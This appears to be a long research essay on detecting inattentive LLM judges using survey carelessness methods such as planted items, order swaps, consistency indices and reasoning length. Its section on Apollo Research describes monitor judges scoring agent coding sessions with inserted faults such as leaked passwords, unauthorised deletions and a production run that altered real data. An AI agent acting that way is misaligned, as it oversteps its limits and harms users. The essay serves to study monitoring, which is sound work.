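In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three, and thousands of web pages explain why. But if the doors are made of glass and the contestant can see the car behind the door they picked, they should stay. A developer can give a judge this glass-door version with the standard answer, "switch, because that wins two-thirds of the time". A judge that recognises the puzzle and grades from memory will mark that answer correct.

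When a planted item alters a well-known puzzle, the change should make the puzzle easier. In the Monty Hall problem, if the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time, but a judge could read every word and still get the probability wrong. If the doors are glass and the contestant can see the car, lack of skill is a much less plausible explanation for a mistake. The developer should also include the original puzzle with the same answer, in case the judge rejects anything that looks like a trick.

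Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, suggest a similar approach for catching survey participants who use chatbots. Their possible checks include modified theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a character in a story believes. They warn that a check may work on some models but not others. An altered puzzle also becomes less reliable once people discuss it online, because later models can learn its answer.

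A supplied document can serve the same purpose as the altered detail. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer depends on an accompanying text. The judge must first decide whether the text contains enough information to answer the question. If both answers attempt the question, the judge should prefer the one that the text supports, breaking ties by completeness and then by concision.

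Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only for choosing the better answer both times. Random choice would score 25%, and always choosing the first answer would score 0%. The table shows four of the eight parts of the benchmark for two of the 20 models.

| What the pair tests | Better answer | Skywork-70B | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text answers the question | The one that answers | 82.4% | 96.0% |
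| The text doesn't answer the question | The one that declines to answer | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| One answer to a question has unsupported claims | The supported one | 48.0% | 84.4% |
| One answer to a question has unnecessary material | The concise one | 21.6% | 15.3% |
| All eight parts | | 39.6% | 55.3% |

A judge that always preferred a response that attempted an answer would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second, and Skywork-70B came fairly close to that. Someone who tested Skywork-70B only on questions the text could answer would have concluded that it checked the text carefully.

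In the fourth row, both models scored below chance. The better answers in that part averaged 116 tokens and the worse ones 281, so the models probably favored longer answers, though favoring one position could also lower the score. Telling the judges exactly which criterion to apply helped somewhat with conciseness and with unanswerable questions, but made little difference overall.

The best model tested, o1, scored 55.3%, but it is now several generations old, so we can infer little from these scores about a judge that someone would deploy today. The paired design is still useful because it exposes a habit without anyone having to guess in advance how strong the habit is.

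Even the correct choices may overstate how well the judges apply the criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and decide whether the judges had used the right criterion. Counting a choice as correct only when they had lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Explanations are weak evidence of what produced a verdict, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them, but a judge can clearly choose the concise answer for reasons unrelated to concision.

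*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) shows another way to make a check hard to pass without reading. The study tested whether language models choose unlawful job-interview questions, and gave human-resources professionals the same task for comparison. Each professional selected 25 questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal law. The professionals' bank also contained two attention checks that could be told apart from the questions only by reading them. One was "This item is not an interview question. Please include it in your selections."

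Only 75 of 149 people passed both checks in a version without any pressure to break the law. In another version, a company memo required interviewers to assess areas that the law puts off limits, and 72 of 150 passed. Some participants in each version also received a detailed reminder of the law. Nghiem and colleagues report the share of unlawful selections for everyone and for those who passed both checks, and from these one can work out the share for everyone else:

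| Version | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No memo, no reminder | 1.2% | about 10% |
| No memo, reminder | 1.0% | about 4% |
| Memo, no reminder | 11.6% | about 12% |
| Memo, reminder | 1.9% | about 11% |

With the memo, the reminder had a large effect on people who passed the checks and hardly any on those who failed, as one would expect if those who failed hadn't read it. Without the memo, though, the reminder seems to have helped people who failed as well. Each group contained only 32 to 42 people, so some of this may be noise. Some careful people probably failed too, because it is reasonable, when an employer asks for interview questions, to leave out a line that says it isn't one.

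The models didn't receive these checks. If they had, the two lines would have been instructions again, and most models would probably have found them. To adapt the idea for a judge, a developer could plant a confident, well-formatted answer whose fourth paragraph mentions that the figures above are invented. The judge isn't told what to do about this sentence, so it has to work out that the answer deserves a low score.

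### Faults inserted into real coding sessions

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses planted items that are much closer to the work judges do. Apollo collected records of real sessions in which AI agents wrote code, and had a language model edit a fault into each. There were five kinds of fault: writing a password into a file, exposing personal data, deleting things without permission, ignoring instructions, and a broad category of safety and security problems.

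The edits have to be realistic, because a judge might otherwise detect the editing instead of the fault. A judge may also grade differently if it detects that it is being tested. The editing model sometimes invented the output of a tool that the agent had never called. A filter removed sessions that looked implausible, leaving 2,904.

Sixteen models then scored the severity of the faults from 1 to 10. Each was told which kind of fault to look for, but not what the editor had inserted or where. This makes the task easier than open-ended monitoring, in which a judge must first notice that something is wrong and then identify the kind of problem.

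The reference scores came from a longer process that used several models and information about the inserted fault. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions most like the reference, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 0.90 points. Averaging the scores of three models from different companies raised the correlation to 0.92. Extended reasoning raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09 but did little for the strongest models.

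It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from inattention. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which altered real data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2 because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Sonnet had read the session and used what it found, but it misjudged how much the violation mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash often graded whether the agent had completed its task. Those errors look more like failures to examine the relevant part of the case, although a low score alone isn't enough to tell them apart from Sonnet's.

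Apollo Research reports correlations and average errors, but not how often each judge missed a fault. To calculate a miss rate, one would need to choose a score that counts as detection and, ideally, have the judge score the original session without the fault. A judge that gives both versions a 7 hasn't detected the fault, even if 7 is the right score for the version with the fault.

The reference scores also came from language models. Apollo Research's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 they reviewed by hand, but models may share mistakes that a review of 100 sessions wouldn't reveal. Errors were highly correlated within the Claude family (up to 0.78) and nearly as highly between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A second Claude model is therefore a poor choice for catching planted faults that the first one missed.

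### How many planted items it takes

Suppose a judge skips 20% of its cases, passes everything it skips, and makes no mistakes on the rest. A developer plants 14 defective answers. The chance that the judge misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 96\%$$

This makes 14 look like enough. But consider another judge that reads every case and wrongly passes 8% of defective answers because some of them are hard. Its chance of missing at least one is

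$$1 - 0.92^{14} \approx 69\%$$

A rule that flags every judge with at least one miss would flag most careful judges. A judge's miss rate should be compared with the rate expected from a rater who reads everything in the same items, not with zero. Andersen and Dichas did this by setting their cutoff at the human pass rate.

In practice, a judge that skips cases also makes mistakes on those it reads. If it skips a share $s$ and misses a share $e$ of the defects it does read, its overall miss rate is

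$$m = s + (1 - s)e$$

With $s$ = 20% and $e$ = 8%, this comes to 26.4%. The next table shows how well different rules separate this judge from the careful one, assuming misses are independent.

| Defects planted | Flag the judge if it misses | Careful judge flagged | Skipping judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 or more | 69% | 99% |
| 14 | 4 or more | 2% | 53% |
| 50 | 8 or more | 4% | 97% |

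With 14 defects, a developer has to either accept many false alarms or miss about half of the judges that skip cases. Fifty defects are enough to separate these two judges well. A judge that skipped only 5% of cases would have a miss rate of 12.6%, much closer to the careful judge's 8%, so detecting it would take several hundred defects.

The formula also works in reverse. If a developer knows $m$ and $e$, the estimated share of skipped cases is

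$$s = \frac{m - e}{1 - e}$$

Measuring $e$ is the hard part. One option is to cut each planted case down to the paragraph with the defect, so that there is little left to skip, and see how often the same judge still misses it. But the defect is also easier to find in a short extract, so the resulting $e$ is probably too low, which makes the estimate of $s$ too high. The formula also assumes that the judge is no more likely to skip hard cases than easy ones.

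Fifty planted items provide less evidence about attention if their defects are all alike. If every item contains the same kind of arithmetic error, a judge that is bad at spotting such errors may miss nearly all of them, even though it reads everything. The defects should therefore vary in kind and in position, including some late in long cases.

The developer should plant sound answers as well as defective ones. A judge that rejects every case it skips will catch all the defects in those cases, so it would score higher on a test made only of defective answers than a judge that reads every case.

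## Consistency under reordering, reversal and irrelevant labels

Unlike planted items, consistency tests don't require anyone to know the right answer. They compare a rater's answers with each other, or with the same rater's answers after a change that shouldn't matter, so a developer can run them on ordinary, unlabelled cases. However, a rater can be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

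### How the survey indices work

The *longstring* index is the length of the longest run of identical answers. Someone who answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 5, 5 has a longstring of 4. It is the simplest way to find straightlining, but if every item on a page points the same way ("I am outgoing", "I am talkative"), a sincere extravert will also produce a long run.

Other indices measure whether answers that belong together agree. For *psychometric synonyms*, a researcher finds pairs of items that correlate strongly across the sample, for example above 0.6, then correlates one respondent's answers to the first item of each pair with their answers to the second. Someone who answers four pairs with 5 and 5, 2 and 1, 4 and 5, and 1 and 2 gets a correlation of 0.89. *Psychometric antonyms* work the same way with pairs of opposite meaning, so a careful respondent should get a strongly negative correlation.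 For *even–odd consistency*, the researcher splits each scale into its even- and odd-numbered items and correlates the respondent's half-scores across scales.

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a whole set of answers is:

$$D = \sqrt{(x - \bar{x})^{T} S^{-1} (x - \bar{x})}$$

Here $x$ is the list of one person's answers, $\bar{x}$ is the list of average answers, and $S$ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each answer varies and which answers tend to go together. Suppose "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" have a correlation of −0.8. A person who is one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 1.1. A person who is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 3.2, even though neither answer is unusual by itself.

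Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues tested these indices in several experiments in *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024). In the first, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a video of an officer candidate and rated his personality on 60 items. Some had to answer carefully, while others had to get through the last third of the items, or all of them, as fast as possible without being caught. The table gives the probability that an index ranks a randomly chosen careless person as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one, so 0.5 is chance.

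| Index | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between halves of a scale, averaged over many random splits | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Psychometric antonyms | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Longstring | no better than chance | 0.64 |
| Score on three bogus items | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Goldammer and colleagues combined all the indices that worked and, allowing 5% false alarms, detected 69% of the people who were careless in the last third. The three bogus items detected 35%.

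Longstring probably did badly because of the instructions, as in the experiment that Denison and Wiernik criticised. Someone trying not to be caught will avoid ticking the same box sixty times. In *More than just noise*, a 2026 study of a survey that did not ask people to avoid being caught, those who failed a planted instruction had an average longest run of 15.2 identical answers, against 9.3 for everyone else.

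Two weaknesses of these measures also matter for AI judges. First, the synonym and antonym indices can't be computed for the most extreme straightliners, who give the same answer to every item, because their answers have no variation to correlate. Goldammer and colleagues couldn't compute the antonym index for three of their careless conscripts for this reason. Second, if most of a sample is careless in the same way, Mahalanobis distance makes the careful respondents the outliers. The same could happen to a careful judge on a panel whose other members all prefer long answers.

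### Order swaps, shuffled rubrics and reversed questions

Run length is a poor measure for judges, because cases usually come in an arbitrary order and most verdicts may correctly be the same. Judge B, the imaginary judge that reads every case, gave the verdict "right" in 836 of 1,000 cases. If the cases were in random order, its longest run of "right" verdicts would typically be about 30.

Always choosing the same position is a better counterpart to straightlining. In an *order swap*, a developer shows the judge answer X followed by answer Y, then reverses the order. A judge that picks the first answer both times has chosen X once and Y once, which counts as a flip.

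Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran order swaps on 21 judges using MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert verdicts. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to one position. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two judges were also almost perfectly consistent when asked the same thing again, with test–retest reliability above 0.95. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability.

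Their measure is a net figure, so it can hide a lot of flipping. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first answer in both orders, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks the second in both. If the judge never declares a tie, then

$$P(\text{picks first}) - 0.5 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}$$

The flip rate is $f_1 + f_2$, which is at least twice the position bias. Qwen 3 8B must therefore have flipped on at least 38% of pairs, ignoring ties. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias of 0.002 is compatible with almost any flip rate, because a judge that picks at random has no position bias. Studies that use order swaps to study attention should report the flip rate as well as the position bias.

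When a judge scores one answer at a time, there is no pair of answers to swap, but the rubric can be reordered or relabelled. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed or shuffled the descriptions of scores 1 to 5, and separately replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. These changes had little effect on GPT-4o's correlation with human scores, which on one benchmark was 0.57 before them and between 0.56 and 0.60 after. Shuffling the descriptions had a larger effect on the small model Qwen3-8B, whose correlation with reference scores from GPT-4.1 fell from 0.66 to 0.51 on a set of 320 answers. But a correlation over a whole dataset can stay the same while many individual scores change, so GPT-4o's results don't establish that its scores were stable.

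Reversing the question works like a reverse-worded survey item. A developer asks "Is this answer correct?" and, in a separate request, "Does this answer contain an error?" A judge that says "yes" to both contradicts itself, like the 22% of people in Krosnick's review who agreed with a statement and its opposite. Reversal is much less useful against a judge that assumes every answer is fine, because its two verdicts, "yes, it's correct" and "no, there's no error", agree.

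### Li's test of paper labels

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied survey methods to models that label text. The material was 816 biomedical papers, and experts had already recorded the main contribution of each: 645 new findings, 109 technical advances and 62 interesting hypotheses. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, read each abstract and chose one of the three labels. Li then changed the question in three ways:

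- **Option randomization** moved the labels but kept the letters in order, so that "New Finding" might change from C to A.
- **Position randomization** moved each label together with its letter, so that "C. New Finding" might come first.
- **Reverse validation** asked which items were *not* the main contribution, and each option combined two of the three labels.

The interventions changed between about 5% and 25% of labels. The 8B model was the least stable, with 10.5% to 25.4% of its labels changing depending on the intervention, while the 405B model averaged a little over 5%. Reversal generally gave the strongest signal, but it is hard to interpret because choosing "New Finding or Technical Advance" as the thing a paper is *not* about takes an extra logical step. A model could read the abstract properly and still get that step wrong.

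These changes can alter the results of research that relies on the labels. With the 70B model's original labels, technical advances received roughly 36% fewer citations than new findings, a statistically significant difference. With the labels from the reversed question, the gap was about 7% and no longer significant.

Li also proposed a reliability score for each label, the *R-score*. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question for each category, such as "Is the main contribution of this paper 'Technical Advance'?" Li takes the model's probability of "yes" for each category and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The R-score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between this result and an even split:

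$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln\left(\frac{p_i}{1/k}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of categories and $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of category $i$. With three categories, an even split scores 0 and complete certainty scores ln 3, or about 1.10. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 score 0.36, and Li treats scores of 0.36 or below as unreliable. For example, the 405B model correctly labelled a paper on predators and prey as a new finding, but its probabilities of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 score only 0.13, so the label counts as unreliable.

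| Model | Unreliable labels, all papers | Unreliable labels, interesting hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.0% | 16.1% |

According to the abstract of Li's paper, about half of the "correct" labels in rare categories were unreliable. The breakdown shows a share close to that only for the smallest model, and this share is of all papers in the category, including those the model got wrong. The two larger models differ by two papers out of 62 in the last column.

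The score also ignores how likely the model was to say "yes" at all, because rescaling discards that information. A model that gives all three categories a 90% chance and one that gives all three a 1% chance both score 0. A model that gives them 2%, 0.1% and 0.1% scores as highly reliable, although it would answer "no" to every question. The cutoffs also don't carry over to other tasks. Li sets "high reliability" at 0.7, but a judge choosing between pass and fail can never score above ln 2, or 0.69.

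Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and its small version is far behind the judges that developers use now. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication on newer models. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, on labelling 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 versions of the task. The versions varied whether the two questions came together or separately, whether the model received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence, but they did not shuffle the options. Each version ran three times.

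Models agreed closely with themselves when the task was repeated unchanged (median kappa 0.91), but less closely between versions of the task (median 0.76). The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and task version, even though the tweets were the same. Human labels also varied between versions, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for hate speech, compared with 5.1 for the models, though people and models did not see the same set of versions.

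Newer models still change their labels when the set-up changes. They were clearly responding to the tweets, though, since differences between tweets accounted for more than half of the variation in labels. Many of the changes probably came from a shift in how offensive a tweet had to be before the model labelled it offensive. For example, asking for confidence raised the share of tweets marked as offensive by 2.3 points. The confidence scores didn't solve the problem, because they also depended on the set-up. All seven models reported lower confidence when they were given six tweets at a time.

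### Labels and pictures that shouldn't matter

Another way to test consistency is to add irrelevant labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added an invented label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the labels and asked again. They also asked the judges to give a short reason for each choice, and counted how often the reasons mentioned the labels.

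The shift in the table is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped. A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | Judge | Material | Shift, in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
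| Human or language model | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | −3 | 46% |
| Male or female author | All six | Both | −6 to 4 | 0% |

These are net figures, so more verdicts could have changed. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the raw rates for GPT-4o's preference for recent explanations. GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when that text was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and none of the reasons given mentioned the date.

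Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between explanations, even though the ethnicity labels made almost no net difference to its choices. Someone who relied on the written reasons would have suspected an ethnicity bias and missed most of the real biases.

Two details of the experiment make the judge's silence about the label less surprising. The output format required the judge to choose before explaining, and a judge that reasons first might mention the label more often. Also, preferring a recent explanation of, say, how vaccines work isn't absurd, although the instructions asked only about correctness and clarity. Marking down a story because its author was "uneducated" is much harder to justify.

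All six judges are now old models. It is also unclear how often the label overrode a real difference in quality and how often it decided a near-tie. The average shift was larger for stories (about 23 points) than for explanations (18), which fits either account, because it is often hard to say which of two stories is better.

Pictures can have a similar effect on judges that grade text. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with phrases like "kick the bucket", which can be idiomatic or literal. Thirteen judges labelled how the phrase was used in each of 200 sentences. The sentence came with a picture of the correct reading, a picture of the wrong one, or no picture, and the judges had instructions to ignore any picture.

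Adding a picture changed 20.5% of labels when it showed the correct reading and 19.4% when it showed the wrong one. When a judge gave different labels with the two pictures, it moved towards the wrong picture's reading only 37% of the time, although Omar and colleagues had expected judges to move towards whatever the picture showed. The presence of a picture seems to have mattered more than its content. Keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6% of labels, so some of these labels would probably have changed after almost any edit.

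The label changes barely affected overall agreement with human annotators, which was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with the correct one and 54.7% with the wrong one. The judges agreed with the annotators on different sentences each time, but on about the same number. GPT-5.2, one of the more consistent judges, still changed 9% to 10% of its labels when a picture was added.

### Criteria that collapse into one

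Many judges score qualities such as correctness and style separately before giving an overall verdict. Researchers can check these scores for a pattern like that of the straightliners who gave honesty, good manners and eleven other qualities the same rating.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, audited four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measured how well the five scores predict the verdict:

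$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, the $\beta$'s are weights estimated from the data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't account for. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them nonlinearly. *Schematic adherence* is the share of variation in the verdicts explained by whichever version fits better.

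For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variation remained unexplained, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning and around 90% without. Some of this may be because the software recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a verdict from the judge's text. Still, it would have been hard to tell from DeepSeek's five scores alone which answer it preferred overall.

The criteria also overlapped heavily, with most pairs having a correlation above 0.93, averaged over the judges. Some overlap is genuine, because a model that gives correct answers will often give complete ones too. But there is no obvious reason for correctness and conciseness to be so closely correlated. A developer could test whether judges distinguish the criteria by including answers that are good on one and bad on another, such as a correct answer that rambles or a concise one with a wrong date.

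High adherence isn't evidence that a judge read the case either. A judge that entered the same random number for all five criteria and the overall verdict would have perfect adherence, because each criterion would predict the verdict exactly.

### Reading the verdict too early

The way a developer extracts a verdict can create flips that the judge would not otherwise make. The developer can let the judge write its response and then find the verdict in the text. To save compute, the developer can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the verdict labels, say "X" and "Y", as the first token of its response, and take the label with the higher one. Software that forces a model to output only permitted labels does much the same thing.

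A problem with the low-compute method is that it returns "X" or "Y" even when the judge wasn't going to begin with a verdict. The judge might have been about to write "Let's compare the two responses", with both labels far down the list of likely first words.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares reading a judge's verdict from its first token with letting the judge finish writing, and tests both methods by swapping the order of the answers. On 924 pairs, the judge would not have begun with a verdict in at least one of the two orders. Swapping the order flipped the verdict on 89.7% of these pairs under the first-token method and on 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. In 827 of the 829 first-token flips, the judge chose whichever answer came first both times.

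The 89.7% was measured before the judge had compared the answers, so it doesn't show that the judge ignored them and voted for the first position. The 47.5% is also poor, since random choices would give a similar figure, and the judges' accuracy on these pairs was near chance with both methods. So the pairs were too hard for these judges, and the first-token method made their indecision look like position bias.

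The 924 pairs all came from small Qwen3 models, because the other two models in the study nearly always began with a verdict. How often a judge begins with a verdict depends on small details such as the labels. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B did so in both orders on 51% of pairs when the labels were "X" and "Y", and on 68% when they were "1" and "2". Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting this rate next to any figure for position bias. Letting the judge write only when it doesn't begin with a verdict avoids most of the problem and takes a fraction of the computation. However, judges that began with a verdict still reversed it in their written reasoning on up to 5.5% of pairs.

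Li's study limited the models to one token of output, so some of its label changes may have the same cause. Llama 3.1 8B began with a verdict on 99.8% of pairs in the experiment by Villuri and colleagues. But they cite another study in which it did so only 9.5% of the time on multiple-choice questions, the format Li used.

### Consistent judges that don't read, and careful judges that flip

Consistent labels do not establish that a judge attended to the case. A program that ignored the abstracts of Li's 816 papers and labelled every one a new finding would be right 79% of the time. Its labels would stay the same when the options were shuffled or the question was reversed, and if it gave every label with complete certainty, it would get the highest possible R-score on every paper. In Li's data, some of the labels that changed under an intervention were more accurate than those that stayed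 the same, mainly among the interesting hypotheses. One explanation is that the models defaulted to "New Finding", so when another label was correct, their answer could stay the same only if it was wrong.

Judge A, which answers "right" to everything, would also be unaffected by irrelevant labels, pictures and shuffled rubrics. Omar and colleagues make this point about their own test, and add that it does not measure whether judges change their answers when the meaning of the sentence changes.

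A judge that changes its verdict when the answers are reordered may still be reading closely. If it adds half a point to whichever answer comes first, it will flip when the true scores are 7.2 and 7.0, but not when they are 8 and 5. A high flip rate on near-equal answers therefore reveals little about whether the judge reads them.

Splitting flips by the size of the quality gap between answers can distinguish judges with the same overall flip rate. For example, suppose two judges each compare 500 near-equal pairs and 500 pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The first judge flips on 38% of the near-equal pairs and 2% of the clear ones, while the second flips on 20% of both. The second pattern is what one would expect from a judge that reads carefully 80% of the time and picks the first answer otherwise. The size of the gap must be established independently of the judge's own scores.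 Annotators' preferences are convenient for this, but annotators may share the judge's habits, so it is safer to create the gap by putting an obvious error into one of two good answers.

The next table shows the share of choices that would change under four comparisons. In the last one, the developer edits the better answer until it is clearly worse than the other, without changing its length.

| Judge | Same request repeated | Order swapped, answers nearly equal | Order swapped, one answer clearly better | Better answer made worse |
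|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads, but leans slightly towards the first answer | near 0% | high | near 0% | near 100% |

The judge that always picks the longer answer has the best record on the first three comparisons, better than the judge that reads the answers, and only the edit shows that it chooses by length.

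## Response time, reasoning length and whether a model can satisfice

Straightliners and people who click at random leave opposite patterns in their answers, but both groups usually finish quickly. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* lists this as a major advantage of timing respondents, because researchers don't have to assume what form carelessness will take. To apply the idea to AI judges, a developer would need a substitute for response time, and the judges would need to be able to reduce their effort.

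### Timing people

Bowling, Huang and DeSimone describe a simple rule that flags anyone who averages less than two seconds per item, or less than 40 seconds on a page of 20 items. Timing each page is better than timing the whole survey, because someone can rush through most of the questions and then take a break, which makes the total time look normal. A break in the middle of a page can hide speeding even when each page is timed.

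A five-word statement and a long maths problem need different minimum times, so test designers often set a threshold for each item based on how long people took on it. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a rule by Wise and Gao that sets the threshold at 10% of the item's average time, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. An item that takes 40 seconds on average gets a threshold of 4 seconds, and one that takes 150 seconds gets the maximum. Other methods use the shape of the distribution. If some people guess and others work on the problem, the times may form two humps, and designers put the threshold between them.

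Wise and Kong (2005) turned these thresholds into a score for each person, called *response-time effort*:

$$\text{RTE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[t_i > T_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $t_i$ is the person's time on item $i$, and $T_i$ is that item's threshold. $\mathbf{1}[t_i > T_i]$ equals 1 if the person took longer than the threshold and 0 otherwise. Someone who took longer than the threshold on 45 of 50 items has a response-time effort of 0.90.

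Answers below the threshold tend to be only roughly as accurate as random guesses. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 15 four-option questions, for which random guessing would be 25% accurate. Rapid guessers were right 33% of the time when the answer was B but only 14% when it was D, because they chose B much more often than D. Similarly, a judge that prefers the first position is more accurate when the better answer comes first.

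Response time is a good measure for detecting people who answer carelessly throughout a questionnaire. In two of the experiments by Goldammer and colleagues, when sets of answers were ranked by average time per item, the probability that a fully careless set ranked as more suspicious than a careful one was 0.87 in one experiment and 0.91 in the other. These probabilities fell to 0.68 and 0.69 when people were careless only in the last third of the questionnaire, presumably because their careful answers diluted the average.

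Any threshold will misclassify some answers, because the response times of guessers and readers overlap. Holopainen and colleagues simulated these times using figures estimated partly from a real test. Rapid guesses had a median of 0.09 seconds and varied a lot, while engaged answers had a median of about 1.8 seconds. With these distributions, if 100 of 1,000 answers were guesses, a threshold of 0.6 seconds would miss about 10 guesses and wrongly flag about 12 engaged answers.

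The simulation also included people who glance at the question before guessing, with a median response time of 665 milliseconds. The same threshold would miss about 53 of their 100 guesses. Raising it to one second would catch 14 more of these guesses but flag about 106 engaged answers instead of 12. Holopainen and colleagues compared five methods for setting thresholds, and one of them set a threshold in a notable share of the simulations that contained no guessing.

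Response-time thresholds misclassify some people more often than others. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods of setting a threshold, using the time each person needed for a simple choice to approximate which answers were really guesses. The methods misclassified 8.0% to 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers and 8.7% to 16.4% from everyone else. An expert who answers at once may look like a guesser, and someone who watches television for a minute before clicking at random passes any test of speed. Survey researchers still have no agreed cutoff for human respondents, according to *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*.

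### From seconds to reasoning tokens

You can tell almost nothing from response time about whether an AI judge used the case, because a language model can't save time by skimming. Its response time depends on the length of the prompt and the response, the hardware, and how many other requests the server is handling. A 600-token response takes 12 seconds at 50 tokens per second, but 30 seconds on a busier server running at 20 tokens per second.

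The nearest substitute for response time is the number of tokens an AI judge writes before its verdict. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they write much more on some problems than on others. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared the length of this reasoning, mainly in DeepSeek-R1, with the time people needed for the same problems. Three researchers have since extended the comparison.

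In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. He collected 15 choices from each person and gave the same pairs to six reasoning models.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested 120 people and eight models on explanations of everyday events. One item begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The rater decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance.

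*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed existing data, including results from H-ARC, a set of abstract puzzles in which people work out a rule from coloured grids.

| Task | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven reasoning tasks (de Varda and colleagues) | Reasoning length and average human time | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | Single decisions | 0.15 to 0.19 |
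| Hate speech (Davidson) | Averages for each combination of offensive terms | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Everyday explanations (Arthur) | Seven reasoning models, adjusted for prompt length | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Everyday explanations (Arthur) | One model without built-in reasoning, adjusted for prompt length | 0.20 |
| Abstract puzzles (Wang) | Rank correlation for five reasoning models | 0.16 to 0.30 |

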